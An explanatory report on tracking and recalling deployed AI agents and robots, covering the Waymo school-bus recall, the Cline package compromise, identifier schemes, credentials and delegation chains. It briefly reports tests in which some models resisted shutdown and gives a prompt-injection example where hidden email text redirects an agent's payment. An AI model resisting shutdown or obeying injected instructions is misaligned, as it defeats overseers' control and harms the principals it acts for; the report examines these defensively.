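# Identifiers, registries and recalls for deployed AI agents and robots

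## What it takes to track and recall an AI agent

Manufacturers and regulators use identifiers, registries and recalls to track and correct products after release. An identifier is a string that refers to one thing within a system, such as a product version or a single machine. A registry is a database that links identifiers to facts, such as who made the product, who has it and whether it is still in service. A recall is an organised effort to repair, replace or remove products already in use because they are unsafe or break a rule. Cars and medical devices have had all three for years. Researchers and governments now propose something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools or a robot body, with little step-by-step human direction. It is an open question whether such a scheme would make it possible to oversee deployed agents effectively.

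A 2025 robotaxi recall illustrates most of what it takes to track and recall an AI agent. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, produced a new version of its driving software on 20 August and deployed it broadly in mid-September. The new version used a different method to predict what other road users would do. This method interacted badly with an older feature that kept Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo reported this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The first event Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued while the bus still had its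 stop arm out.

Someone then had to find the affected cars, work out who was responsible for them, and stop or repair them. Waymo could do all of this itself because it owned every car and could look up which software each one ran. It counted 3,067 affected cars. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo entered "No Dealers" and "No Owners" on the form where a carmaker would give the dates of its letters to dealers and owners.

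It is less clear whether the correction worked. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. A week after the last car was updated, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had done so or had fixed the software. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later examined further incidents in Austin from January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo declared the fix complete, and NHTSA wants to know why. Waymo had a full list of its cars and a remote connection to each, which are close to ideal conditions for a recall.

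Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install on their own computers. On 17 February 2026, an unauthorized person published a version of its command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. The harm was slight because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) lists the severity as low. But the version stayed up for about eight hours, and the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time (The Hacker News, 2026). Cline's maintainers released a corrected version the same morning, but users had to repair the copies already installed. The maintainers published instructions for them to update, check the version number, look for OpenClaw and uninstall it if unwanted. The download count did not identify the affected machines or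 their owners, or show how many machines were affected, since one machine can account for several downloads.

### Models, agents, instances and the people behind them

A recall has to specify what is being recalled, which for AI could be a model or the agent that contains it. A model is a large set of trained numerical parameters that turns an input, such as text, into an output. An agent is a model together with whatever lets it act, usually standing instructions, tools, some form of memory, and a program that runs the model repeatedly until the task is done. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe agents by four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. The Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

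An agent can go wrong while its model stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes outside the model. The company had lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, shipped a faulty routine for clearing old reasoning out of a session, and added an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to hurt the quality of the code. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected. A registry that listed only the model, such as "Opus 4.6", would have shown no change.

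An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and permissions. The clearing fault in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so two instances of the same version could behave differently at the same time. A robot also has a body, which usually outlasts its software. A Waymo car runs many software versions over its life. In 2025 Waymo recalled only the software, covering every release from 20 August up to but not including the 5 November release, on cars capable of driving without a human.

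The people and organisations involved also have distinct roles. The provider develops and supplies the model, agent or robot. The deployer puts it to use. The principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Waymo is both provider and deployer, and its passenger is the principal, at least in choosing the destination. With Cline, the maintainers provide the agent, and a programmer who installs it for personal use is both deployer and principal. There are often more parties, because one company trains the model and another builds the agent.

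Bengio and colleagues divide the work of identification among four parties. They want model developers to signal material changes, such as further training, and agent developers to build the systems that issue credentials. A credential is signed data that an agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do. Deployers would keep the credentials current, and cloud platforms would tie them to a trusted computing environment so that a stolen credential would not work elsewhere. The division is sensible, but it needs every party to do its share, and a fault can start with any of them.

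### What a traceable identity is for

According to the companion report, identifiers and credentials help people verify whom they are dealing with, attribute actions to an agent or deployment afterwards, and intervene when a system malfunctions or causes harm.

A payment shows how verifying an agent, attributing an action to it and stopping it differ. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that carries out a transaction with a bank. The company running the agent sends the bank a unique ID, perhaps with information that the agent has met certain security standards. The bank uses this to verify the agent, and can then refuse the transaction or take extra precautions. If the payment later turns out to be wrong, an investigator can use the bank's records to attribute it to a particular agent. This is otherwise hard when several agents pass work to one another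 and nobody can tell which one acted, or on whose authority. If the agent is still sending wrong payments, someone also has to stop it.

These functions have different requirements. Verification requires a credential that the bank can check immediately. Attribution requires records that outlast the agent, and some agents last only minutes. Bengio and colleagues point to systems that create, clone and destroy short-lived agents for single tasks. Intervention requires a way to trace the identifier to the running system, and a person with the power to change that system. A bank could verify an agent correctly and log all its payments even if no one could switch the agent off.

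Recall is a form of intervention, and it depends heavily on where the agent runs. The provider of a hosted agent runs the model on its own computers, so it can see the inputs and outputs and change the software centrally. Chan notes that people who run agents on their own hardware or on rented machines are responsible for attaching the identifier and monitoring the agent themselves, and some will not bother. Chan suggests that banks and other services could require a digital signature before giving such an agent access. That would give people a reason to identify the agents they run, but it would not stop a faulty agent from running where no signature is required.

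### Device codes, vehicle numbers and recalls

Much of the thinking about tracking AI agents borrows from older systems, such as the one for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule *Unique Device Identification System* (2013) requires the label of a medical device to carry a unique device identifier (UDI), with some exceptions. FDA's *UDI Basics* divides this code into a fixed device identifier, which names the manufacturer and the model or version, and a variable production identifier, which gives one or more of the lot number, serial number, expiry date and date of manufacture. A code with a serial number identifies a single device, while a code with only a lot number identifies the whole batch. Manufacturers must also send product information to a central database, but it holds only the model part of the code, and its public search pages contain nothing about who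 uses a device. The purpose, according to FDA's *Unique Device Identifier Overview*, is to increase "electronic tracking abilities for devices involved in adverse events". However, the rule binds whoever labels the device, so it doesn't ensure that hospitals record the code.

A vehicle identification number (VIN) is a 17-character code that identifies a single vehicle. The opening characters identify the manufacturer and type of vehicle, and the closing ones are a serial number, so the VIN serves the purpose of both halves of a UDI. The more important difference is that other people already have reasons to record the VIN. US states record it with the owner's name and address when they register a car, and manufacturers can use those records to mail recall notices. Owners can also enter the VIN on NHTSA's website to see whether a recall covers their car. The link between a car and its current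 owner depends on a registration system that exists mostly for other purposes, and it weakens when the car changes hands and nobody updates the record.

Under American vehicle law, a recall is a formal procedure and need not involve returning the product. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, say how many units it affects, notify the owners and offer a remedy, normally free of charge. Waymo's Safety Board, for example, decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, fifteen days after the last car had received its new software. The regulator can step in before or after a recall. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the school-bus incidents on 17 October, before Waymo decided on a fix, and its query of November 2026 concerns whether the remedy was adequate. When a recall does require a repair visit, a substantial share of owners do not take the car in.

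### The chain from identifier to repair

A working system of this kind has seven links:

1. Identify: give each unit an identifier that distinguishes it from units that might need different treatment.
2. Register: enter the identifier in a database with the facts that matter, such as version and provider.
3. Link: connect the entry to whoever holds or runs the unit now.
4. Detect: notice a fault and trace it to a version, a batch or a single unit.
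5. Decide: have someone with the authority to do so order a remedy.
6. Remedy: repair, update, suspend or withdraw the affected units.
7. Check: confirm that the fault has gone.

Units can drop out at several of these points, and the losses multiply:

share of faulty units made safe = share registered × share of those linked to a current holder × share of those given the remedy × share of those in which it works

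Each rate is conditional on the one before. With R for registered, L for linked, T for treated and W for a remedy that works, the formula is the chain rule of probability:

P(R, L, T and W) = P(R) × P(L | R) × P(T | R, L) × P(W | R, L, T)

No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If half of the faulty units are missing from the registry, no campaign that works from the registry can make more than half of them safe, however good the letters or the repair. The conditions also make it risky to combine rates from different sources. Owners who receive a letter may well be the ones who look after their cars, so a repair rate measured among them would overstate the rate for all owners.

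The formula leaves out detection and decision because they do not happen unit by unit. Until someone notices the fault and orders a remedy, the share treated is zero, and the faulty units keep running. At Waymo, 56 days passed between the first known event and the last updated car. At Anthropic, the investigation began in early March and the last of the three faults ended on 20 April. Each change had reached different users at different times, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problem.

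According to Waymo, the first three factors were all 1, so the result depends entirely on the fourth. That factor works differently for software than for mechanical parts, because a botched brake repair leaves one car unsafe, while a wrong correction to shared software is wrong in every car that receives it. For Cline the formula gives zero because there was no registry of installed copies, although some users no doubt read the advisory and cleaned up their machines. The formula counts only repairs made through the chain, not those people make on their own initiative. It also requires a count of the faulty units, which was easy to get for Waymo's 3,067 cars but may be a guess for software that anyone can download and copy.

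The test from here on is whether the chain changes what happens to a faulty system, so having a database is not enough. Chan makes much the same point about visibility in general, that information reduces risk only if someone has a process for acting on it, and adds that delay could be harmful because AI is moving quickly. Even the Waymo recall does not clearly pass this test. The cars had their new software more than three weeks before the company filed its report on 10 December, so the filing cannot have brought about the repair. NHTSA's evaluation of 17 October may have sped up the repair, but Waymo's chronology does not mention the evaluation, and the dates alone cannot show whether it did. The filing did put on public record which versions were faulty and what the remedy was supposed to do, and NHTSA is now measuring the later incidents against that record. If the query leads to a second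 correction that keeps the cars stationary behind school buses, the recall will have made a difference to how they behave.

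## Deciding what an agent's identifier refers to

A car is easy to count because it has one body. Its owner can replace the engine, repaint the doors and install new driving software, and it is still the same car with the same VIN. A software agent has no such body. Anyone who has its files can copy it, run a thousand copies at once and delete them all within minutes. Unless a developer adds memory, an agent keeps nothing from one session to the next. Its provider can replace the model overnight, and the agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task.

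*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented case set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on another company's model, while small open-source Qwen agents probe the router and an Alexa device coordinates. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent named "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which approved one of the connections.

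It is hard to say how many agents took part. The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. Copying is also ambiguous, since a developer can copy the model's parameters alone, the parameters with their instructions, or the entire conversation so far. *The Pando Problem*, an online essay, compares AI systems to Pando, a stand of genetically identical aspens with shared roots. Someone felling a tree there counts trunks, while someone worried about a root disease counts one plant. The right unit for an agent likewise depends on what an overseer needs to do.

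### Five things an identifier could name

An identifier for a model version would help most when a fault comes from training, because everyone who built on that version could find out that the fault affects them. However, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that two deployments of the same parameters have the same identity at this level even when they behave differently. The usual document for a model is a model card, which describes its training data, intended uses and test results but does not guarantee that the model someone is running is the one on the card.

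Cline's maintainers treated the agent product as the unit to identify when they told users to check their version number. This is the natural unit for recalling something the provider shipped, but it doesn't cover whatever customers add afterwards.

Those additions belong to the deployment, which is one deployer's configured use of a product. A clinic's booking agent, for example, has the clinic's own instructions and access to its calendar. According to Otsuka and colleagues, most identity-related weaknesses arise in the deployment, because an attacker can insert instructions, steal credentials or misuse tools without tampering with the model. A deployment identifier should lead to somebody who can switch the agent off. But it does not distinguish between sessions, and the same configuration may run as thousands of processes at once.

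An investigator needs an instance identifier to find out which of those thousands sent a wrong payment. A bank could also use it to block one misbehaving copy without blocking the others. An instance identifier alone is not much use for recalls, because a list of instance numbers does not show which instances share a faulty component.

Many organisations currently identify only the principal, or something close to it. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings a program sends to gain access to a service. The service's log then shows whose key was used. That may be enough to bill or sue someone, but it is a poor way to find faulty software, because one principal may use dozens of different agents and the same fault may affect agents used by thousands of principals.

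### An identifier with facts attached

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance an ID that also carries information about larger units. The ID contains an identifier and attributes, which are any facts that could matter to someone dealing with the instance. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one plane and can be used to look up its incident and maintenance history.

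The format they examine has two parts, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and the second belongs to one instance only. They suggest that deployers begin by attaching a system card (a model card for the whole system), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. An instance, as they use the word, is roughly one chat session. They also work out what should happen to the ID when something changes:

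| Event | Treatment of the ID |
|---|---|
| A user opens a new chat | New instance identifier |
| A user reloads a saved session | Keep the old ID, since earlier incidents and context still matter |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues both versions | A separate ID for each branch, with links to their common ancestor |
| A user combines several instances into one | New ID with links to the parts |
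| Someone fine-tunes the system, that is, trains it further on new examples | New system identifier with a link to the old one |
| The underlying model changes | New system identifier |

The links are most useful for sub-agents. In one hypothetical case, a user has an agent make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents through several deployers. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone company, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, investigators can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

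The scheme works only if deployers notice that a new instance exists, which they often cannot do. A user can combine the answers of two hosted instances in a program at home, or paste an old conversation into a new session, and no link will record that the instances are related. The attributes can also go out of date. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in settings such as large payments and contact with people, and think that instances without IDs should still be able to use services.

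### What a model hash identifies

A cryptographic hash may look like a firmer identifier. It is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice two different files never produce the same one. Two people who have downloaded a model can compare hashes to see whether their files match. In a recall, anyone could check their files against a published list of hashes.

However, the hash covers only the file. Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026 while its models stayed the same, so their hashes would have matched throughout. All instances of a model share its hash, so the hash cannot distinguish a hijacked instance from a normal one. A hash can also be too specific. People often store a model's parameters at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. This changes the hash, although the model behaves much as before and probably keeps its faults. A recall list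 would need an entry for every such variant, and anyone can make new variants.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, make the hash part of one of four layers of identity. The others cover how the agent behaves, which cryptographic keys it controls and which human delegated authority to it. They criticise an earlier scheme that listed the hash as a plain entry in the agent's identity document, because the entry doesn't prove which model is running. An operator could register an agent with a harmless model, let it build up a good reputation and then swap in a malicious model without changing the entry.

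### Keeping the identity when the model changes

Someone whose assistant has handled their mail for a year will probably regard it as the same assistant after a change of model, provided it still remembers what they asked it to do. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, turn this intuition into a definition. An agent at time t is

P_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)

where I is its installed identity, including its name, relationships and values, M is its private memory and unfinished work, and B is its "body", which means its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the program that runs the model and the host computer are all replaceable. A move to another model preserves the agent if I and B keep the same version and the new memory continues the old one. New prompts or tools produce a new revision of the body, but the agent remains the same.

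Zhao and Zhao tried this with their own system, Enoch. One installed agent kept its identity, memory and the numbers of its past tasks through a change of host, a switch from OpenAI's Codex to Claude, and a move to another chat service. The test does not show that the agent behaved the same way afterwards, and they do not claim that it did.

The definition is difficult to use for a recall because it leaves out the model, which may well be the faulty part. Memory does not determine how many agents there are either. If someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies have the same name, memory and identifier. Zhao and Zhao therefore require a separate record of which copy has the authority to continue. This works for copies that follow the rules, but their design does not cover a malicious copy with its own working credentials. Someone else would have to revoke those credentials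 to stop it.

Hospitals can replace the tubes, tables and consoles of machines such as CT scanners, which raises a similar problem. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires one unique device identifier (UDI) for the whole scanner, placed on the assembly "most unlikely to be exchanged during the lifetime of the system". Any component that is itself a device and is on sale separately must have its own UDI. On a robot, the lasting part would usually be the frame. For a software agent, it could be the memory, and the model, which often comes from another company, would have a separate identifier. Recording both identifiers avoids having to decide whether an agent with a new model is still the same agent.

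### Consistent behaviour is not proof of identity

If an agent's identity lies in its name, history and values, it might seem possible to recognise the agent by what it says and does. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, a companion paper from September, built a benchmark of how faithfully agents express an installed identity. They write that identity as a contract:

I = (C, L, Q, V, O, G)

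C contains the agent's core properties, such as its name. L is the agent's lineage and relationships, including the "parent" it descends from. Q is the agent's mission and lasting commitments, V is its values and their order of priority, and O is its usual ways of working. G is the set of rules on who may change the contract.

The researchers wrote sixteen fictional profiles and installed each one with three versions of GPT-5.6, making 48 agents. Every agent went through 32 tests, giving 1,536 responses. In some tests, the agent had to state a single fact. In others, it had to describe itself, make a decision that depended on its values, resist a false claim about its origin or accept an authorised change. Each test began in a new conversation, and the agent reloaded its profile from a file. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers also searched the text for exact names.

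When asked about their direct parent, all 48 agents gave the right name. When asked more generally who they were and where they came from, only one mentioned its parent, while 14 gave their own full name and 39 gave the label of the software package they ran in. In a follow-up with eight profiles, spelling out the wanted facts in the request raised the number of agents that gave their name, parent and collaborator together from zero to seven. The agents therefore had the information, but whether they used it depended on the wording. In tests of resistance to false claims about identity, the three models' average scores were between 53% and 70%. These grades are rough. On half of the material, Claude graded the same responses an average of 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra, the main grader, did.

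Such tests would not reliably recognise a particular agent. A genuine agent could fail by leaving out its parent, and an impostor with a copy of the profile could pass. In the benchmark, three separate agents shared each of the sixteen identities and had the same correct answers, so correct answers could not tell them apart. Zhao and Zhao state that they do not test cryptographic identity or whether two runs belong to the same security principal. They also did not follow any agent through a change of model, so the results cannot show whether an identity survives one. A sudden change in an agent's answers could still be a useful warning that someone has altered it.

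### Counting agents for liability

Courts need to count agents to know whom to hold liable. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalize the agents themselves. They argue that thin identification is not enough because principals often cannot foresee or watch what their agents do. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system in which Walmart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee could not.

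The thick kind is harder because agents have to be counted by their goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both to deter them. Copies of an AI model could be like either pair, and there is little evidence about which. In tests by Palisade Research, some models resisted shutdown more when their instructions said that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But the same instructions also said that the model would never run again, which may have had its own effect.

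Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. The owners' names would be on record, and an act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. The A-corp would hold assets in its own name, so courts could confiscate them (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, 2026). They expect the AI managers to guard those assets by sharing control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that failed to do so would run out of money and computing power, and the survivors would be coherent agents that respond to penalties.

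The ownership rule resembles ordinary company law and could work without anyone knowing an AI system's goals. The claim that competition would sort AI systems into coherent units is an untested prediction. Either way, an A-corp's identifier would not be enough for a recall. The authors say an ordinary corporation can persist even if every part of it is replaced, so an A-corp could change all its models and remain the same defendant. This suits a victim seeking damages, but someone trying to find every copy of a faulty model needs another identifier.

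### When a change calls for a new identifier

If each layer has its own identifier, someone has to decide which changes require a new one. Safe and unsafe versions share the same identifier if identifiers change too rarely, and an agent's history becomes hard to follow if they change too often without links between old and new.

American device law leaves much of this decision to the company whose label is on the product. eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* (2013), the online text of the federal rule, requires the company to assign a new device identifier when a change "results in a new version or model". It defines a version or model as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition are "within limits set by the labeler", so a company that sets wide limits can change a device considerably without changing its identifier. But a company may not reuse a discontinued version's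 identifier for a different device, and if it relabels a device, it must keep a record that connects the new identifier to the old one.

Under the European Union's medical device regulation, a manufacturer must give software a new device identifier after any modification that changes its original performance, its safety or intended use, or the interpretation of data. The regulation's examples include "new or modified algorithms", a different operating platform and new user interfaces. Minor revisions, such as bug fixes and security patches, need only a new production identifier. A broader code for the product family connects software with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design, according to the European Commission's *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software*.

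None of these codes necessarily identifies one installed copy. The regulation says "unique" "does not imply serialisation of individual production units", and for software the production identifier identifies the release, so two hospitals with the same release can have the same code. Software without a user interface must also be able to transmit its UDI through a programming interface so that other programs can read it, a requirement that would suit agents well.

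Waymo's new prediction method of August 2025 would clearly be a new algorithm under the European test, if that test applied to cars. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep its answers short is harder to classify, because it looked like a small adjustment at first. Nobody can reliably apply a rule that depends on a change's effects before knowing those effects. This is a good reason to give every release its own code, however minor it seems, and to reserve the more demanding test for deciding when a product counts as a new version.

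For vehicles, the software identifier is tied to legal approval. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers software updates and the systems that manage them. It works together with type approval, an authority's confirmation that a type of vehicle meets a particular regulation. The manufacturer defines an RXSWIN, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* expands as "Regulation Software Identification Number". The X stands for the number of the regulation. Steering comes under UN Regulation 79, so in an example from the testing company UL, the identifier for steering software begins with "RX79". According to the software firm itemis, manufacturers must be able to show which software versions each number covers, and must assess whether each update affects the approval.

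If an identifier referred to an agent's configuration, a buyer could use it to check whether an earlier safety assessment still applies. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent that can only read invoices, and the deployer then lets it make payments. The model is the same, but the evaluator has not tested the agent with this new permission. The agent's identifier would therefore have to change, even though the model's would not.

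### One agent through three changes

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent called Marlow, which keeps its name and memory while the company replaces its model, prompt and tools one after another. A layered scheme would record the following:

| Date | Change | Agent | Model | Prompt | Tools | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Start | A-17 | Model 1 | Prompt 1 | Tools 1 | R1 |
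| 1 April | New model | A-17 | Model 2 | Prompt 1 | Tools 1 | R2 |
| 1 May | New prompt | A-17 | Model 2 | Prompt 2 | Tools 1 | R3 |
| 1 June | New tools | A-17 | Model 2 | Prompt 2 | Tools 2 | R4 |

The identifiers of the deployer and principal stay the same, and each running copy also has an instance identifier. By Zhao and Zhao's definition, Marlow is one agent throughout, with new revisions of its body in May and June. Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, the April change requires a new system identifier. The European device rules would probably require a new device identifier in April, because the algorithm is new. They might also require one in May, depending on what the new prompt does, and in June, if the tools count as "new channels for interoperability".

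On 15 June, the developer of Model 1 discovers a dangerous fault in it and orders a recall. The result depends on whether the search covers only the model that each agent runs now, or also its history and its links to other entries:

| Agent | Model on 15 June | Search by current model | Search that includes history and links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow | Model 2 | Missed | Found as a former user of Model 1 |
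| A copy of Marlow from March, in a second office | Model 1 | Found | Found |
| A registered sub-agent that reads invoices for Marlow | Model 1 | Found | Found |
| Another company's agent | Fine-tuned version of Model 1 | Missed | Found through the link to Model 1 |
| An unregistered copy of Marlow on an employee's laptop | Model 1 | Missed | Missed |

Four of these agents still run Model 1 or a version derived from it. The narrow search finds two of them. The wider search finds three, missing only the laptop copy because it is not in the registry.

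The narrow search correctly indicates that Marlow does not need a new model, but somebody should check the orders Marlow placed with Model 1 throughout March. Its memory may also contain mistaken notes that Model 1 wrote and Model 2 now relies on. Searching by name is risky if the copy in the second office kept the identifier A-17, because an instruction to shut down A-17 could stop the original and leave the faulty copy running. If the registry listed only top-level agents, a search by model would also miss the sub-agent, since Marlow's entry shows Model 2.

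The model's identifier would not help if the fault were in Prompt 2. The company might recall R3, the release that introduced the prompt, but Marlow has been running R4 with the same prompt since 1 June. The recall would reach Marlow only if the registry listed the parts of every release.

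## Proving that an agent is the one its identifier names

When Marlow orders printer paper, the supplier's computer receives a message with the identifier A-17. The identifier is weak evidence by itself that agent A-17 sent the message, because any program can send the same four characters. VINs can also be faked, but a thief has to make a false plate for each stolen car, while a thousand programs can easily copy an agent's identifier and use it at once.

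The simplest way for an agent to support its claim to a name is to send a secret, such as a password or an API key, along with it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn that API keys do not prove identity, since anyone who obtains a key can use it. Developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The agent also sends the secret with each request that relies on it, so every tool that handles the request has a chance to copy it.

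### Signing without giving away the secret

A digital signature lets an agent prove that it holds a secret without sending it. The agent has two linked keys. It keeps the private key to itself and gives the public key to anyone who asks. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d, which reverses the effect of e. To sign a message m, written as a number, the agent computes

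s = m^d mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone can then compute s^e mod n and see whether the result is m.

Suppose the keys are the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The signature on the message 4 is 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the check gives 16^3 mod 33 = 4. If somebody changes the message to 5, the old signature fails the check, and making the right one (14) requires d. With numbers this small, anyone can work out d, because 33 is 3 × 11. Real RSA keys commonly use an n of more than 600 digits, and the method's security depends on how hard it is to factor such a number. In practice, the agent signs a hash of the message.

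A signature shows that the sender holds a particular private key, but the supplier still has to learn that this key belongs to A-17. That is the job of the credential, in which an issuer vouches for the link. Marlow's order for $300 of paper might go like this:

1. Marlow sends its credential, a short file signed by the issuer. It contains the identifier A-17, Marlow's public key, the issuer's name, the service it is meant for, what Marlow may do there and an expiry time.
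2. The supplier checks the issuer's signature, and also checks that this issuer has the authority to vouch for A-17.
3. The supplier sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has not used before.
4. Marlow signs the challenge together with the order.
5. The supplier checks this signature with the public key in the credential.
6. The supplier checks that a $300 order is within Marlow's permissions (the credential's "scope"), that the credential has not expired and that the issuer has not revoked it.

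The second half of step 2 is needed because an impostor could set up its own issuer and sign a technically valid credential for A-17. The supplier must therefore find out independently who may vouch for that identifier. The fresh number in step 3 stops an eavesdropper from recording Marlow's signature and reusing it later. Signing the order as well as the number prevents anyone from changing 10 boxes to 1,000 on the way.

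### Acting for someone else

Marlow buys on behalf of a company, so the supplier also needs to know that someone there authorised the purchase. Many people give the agent their own login. NIST's specialists object that this makes it hard for the service to tell the agent from the person, which matters most in fields such as finance, where someone may later deny making a transaction. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar, offers a better way. The purchasing manager logs in and approves limited access, and an authorisation server issues Marlow a separate token. The token can name the manager as the person whose authority Marlow is using, and Marlow as the one acting.

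Now suppose that Marlow starts a sub-agent to compare prices. Its authority should never exceed Marlow's. If A₀ is everything the manager may do, and Gₖ is what the party at step k grants to the next one, the authority that remains after k steps should be

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Gₖ

The symbol ∩ keeps only what both sets contain, so authority can shrink along the chain but cannot grow. If the manager may spend $5,000 and grants Marlow $500 for office supplies, Marlow cannot grant the sub-agent $1,000, but it could grant less, such as permission only to read price lists. A supplier that receives a signed record of every step can verify that no grant exceeds the one before it. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles the first step well but that no deployed standard covers checking longer chains. The formula limits each grant but not the total, so Marlow could give ten sub-agents $500 each and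 every grant would pass the test.

Even a complete chain does not show that the principal wanted a particular action. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat this as a version of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who has none. For example, a supplier's email might contain hidden text telling Marlow to send the next payment to a new account. Marlow's credential is genuine and its permissions include payments, but the instruction came from a stranger. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each tool call to be checked for whose authority the agent is using and where the instruction came from.

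NIST's specialists expect people who receive too many approval requests to click "allow" out of habit, as some already do when attackers flood them with login prompts. This could happen to the manager if they had to approve every action personally.

### Login standards, decentralised identifiers and hardware keys

Most companies will probably start with the standards they already use. Besides OAuth, these include SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs. A SPIFFE system checks facts about a process, such as its machine and cloud account, then issues it a short-lived certificate. It can do this for thousands of instances without anyone enrolling each one by hand. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work as the most mature option for authentication, but add that such a certificate "authenticates the container and not the content". SPIFFE also works most easily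 inside one organisation, or between organisations that have agreed to trust each other's issuers.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) suit agents that deal with strangers. A DID's controller can create it without asking a central registry, and the DID leads to a document that lists its current public keys. Issuers can then make signed statements, known as verifiable credentials, about the DID. One might come from Marlow's company, confirming that it deploys the agent, and another from a laboratory that tested the agent. Marlow could show each supplier only the statements that supplier needs. But anyone can create any number of DIDs, and without credentials, a DID shows only that the same key holder has come back. Even with credentials, each supplier has to decide which issuers to believe.

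A third approach is to keep the private key in a security chip that signs messages but does not release the key. If someone copies all of Marlow's files to another computer, the copy cannot sign as Marlow. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to hardware, because model weights are so easy to copy.

The three approaches can work together. A chip could hold the key that goes with a DID, and an OAuth token could refer to either. All three need a way to replace a key without losing the agent's history. In *SoulAuth*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent identity record to which keys, sessions and software clients attach. They warn that a login can succeed but be recorded under the wrong agent, for instance because the system treated a new key as a new agent. When they tested their own program against these principles,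 it met them only partly, with gaps in how it attributed past events.

### The Agent Identity Registry System

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes combining hardware keys with a worldwide registry. Christopher Drake, who runs the identity service 1id.com, wrote it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is his own draft, not an adopted standard, and the latest version expires on 30 April 2027.

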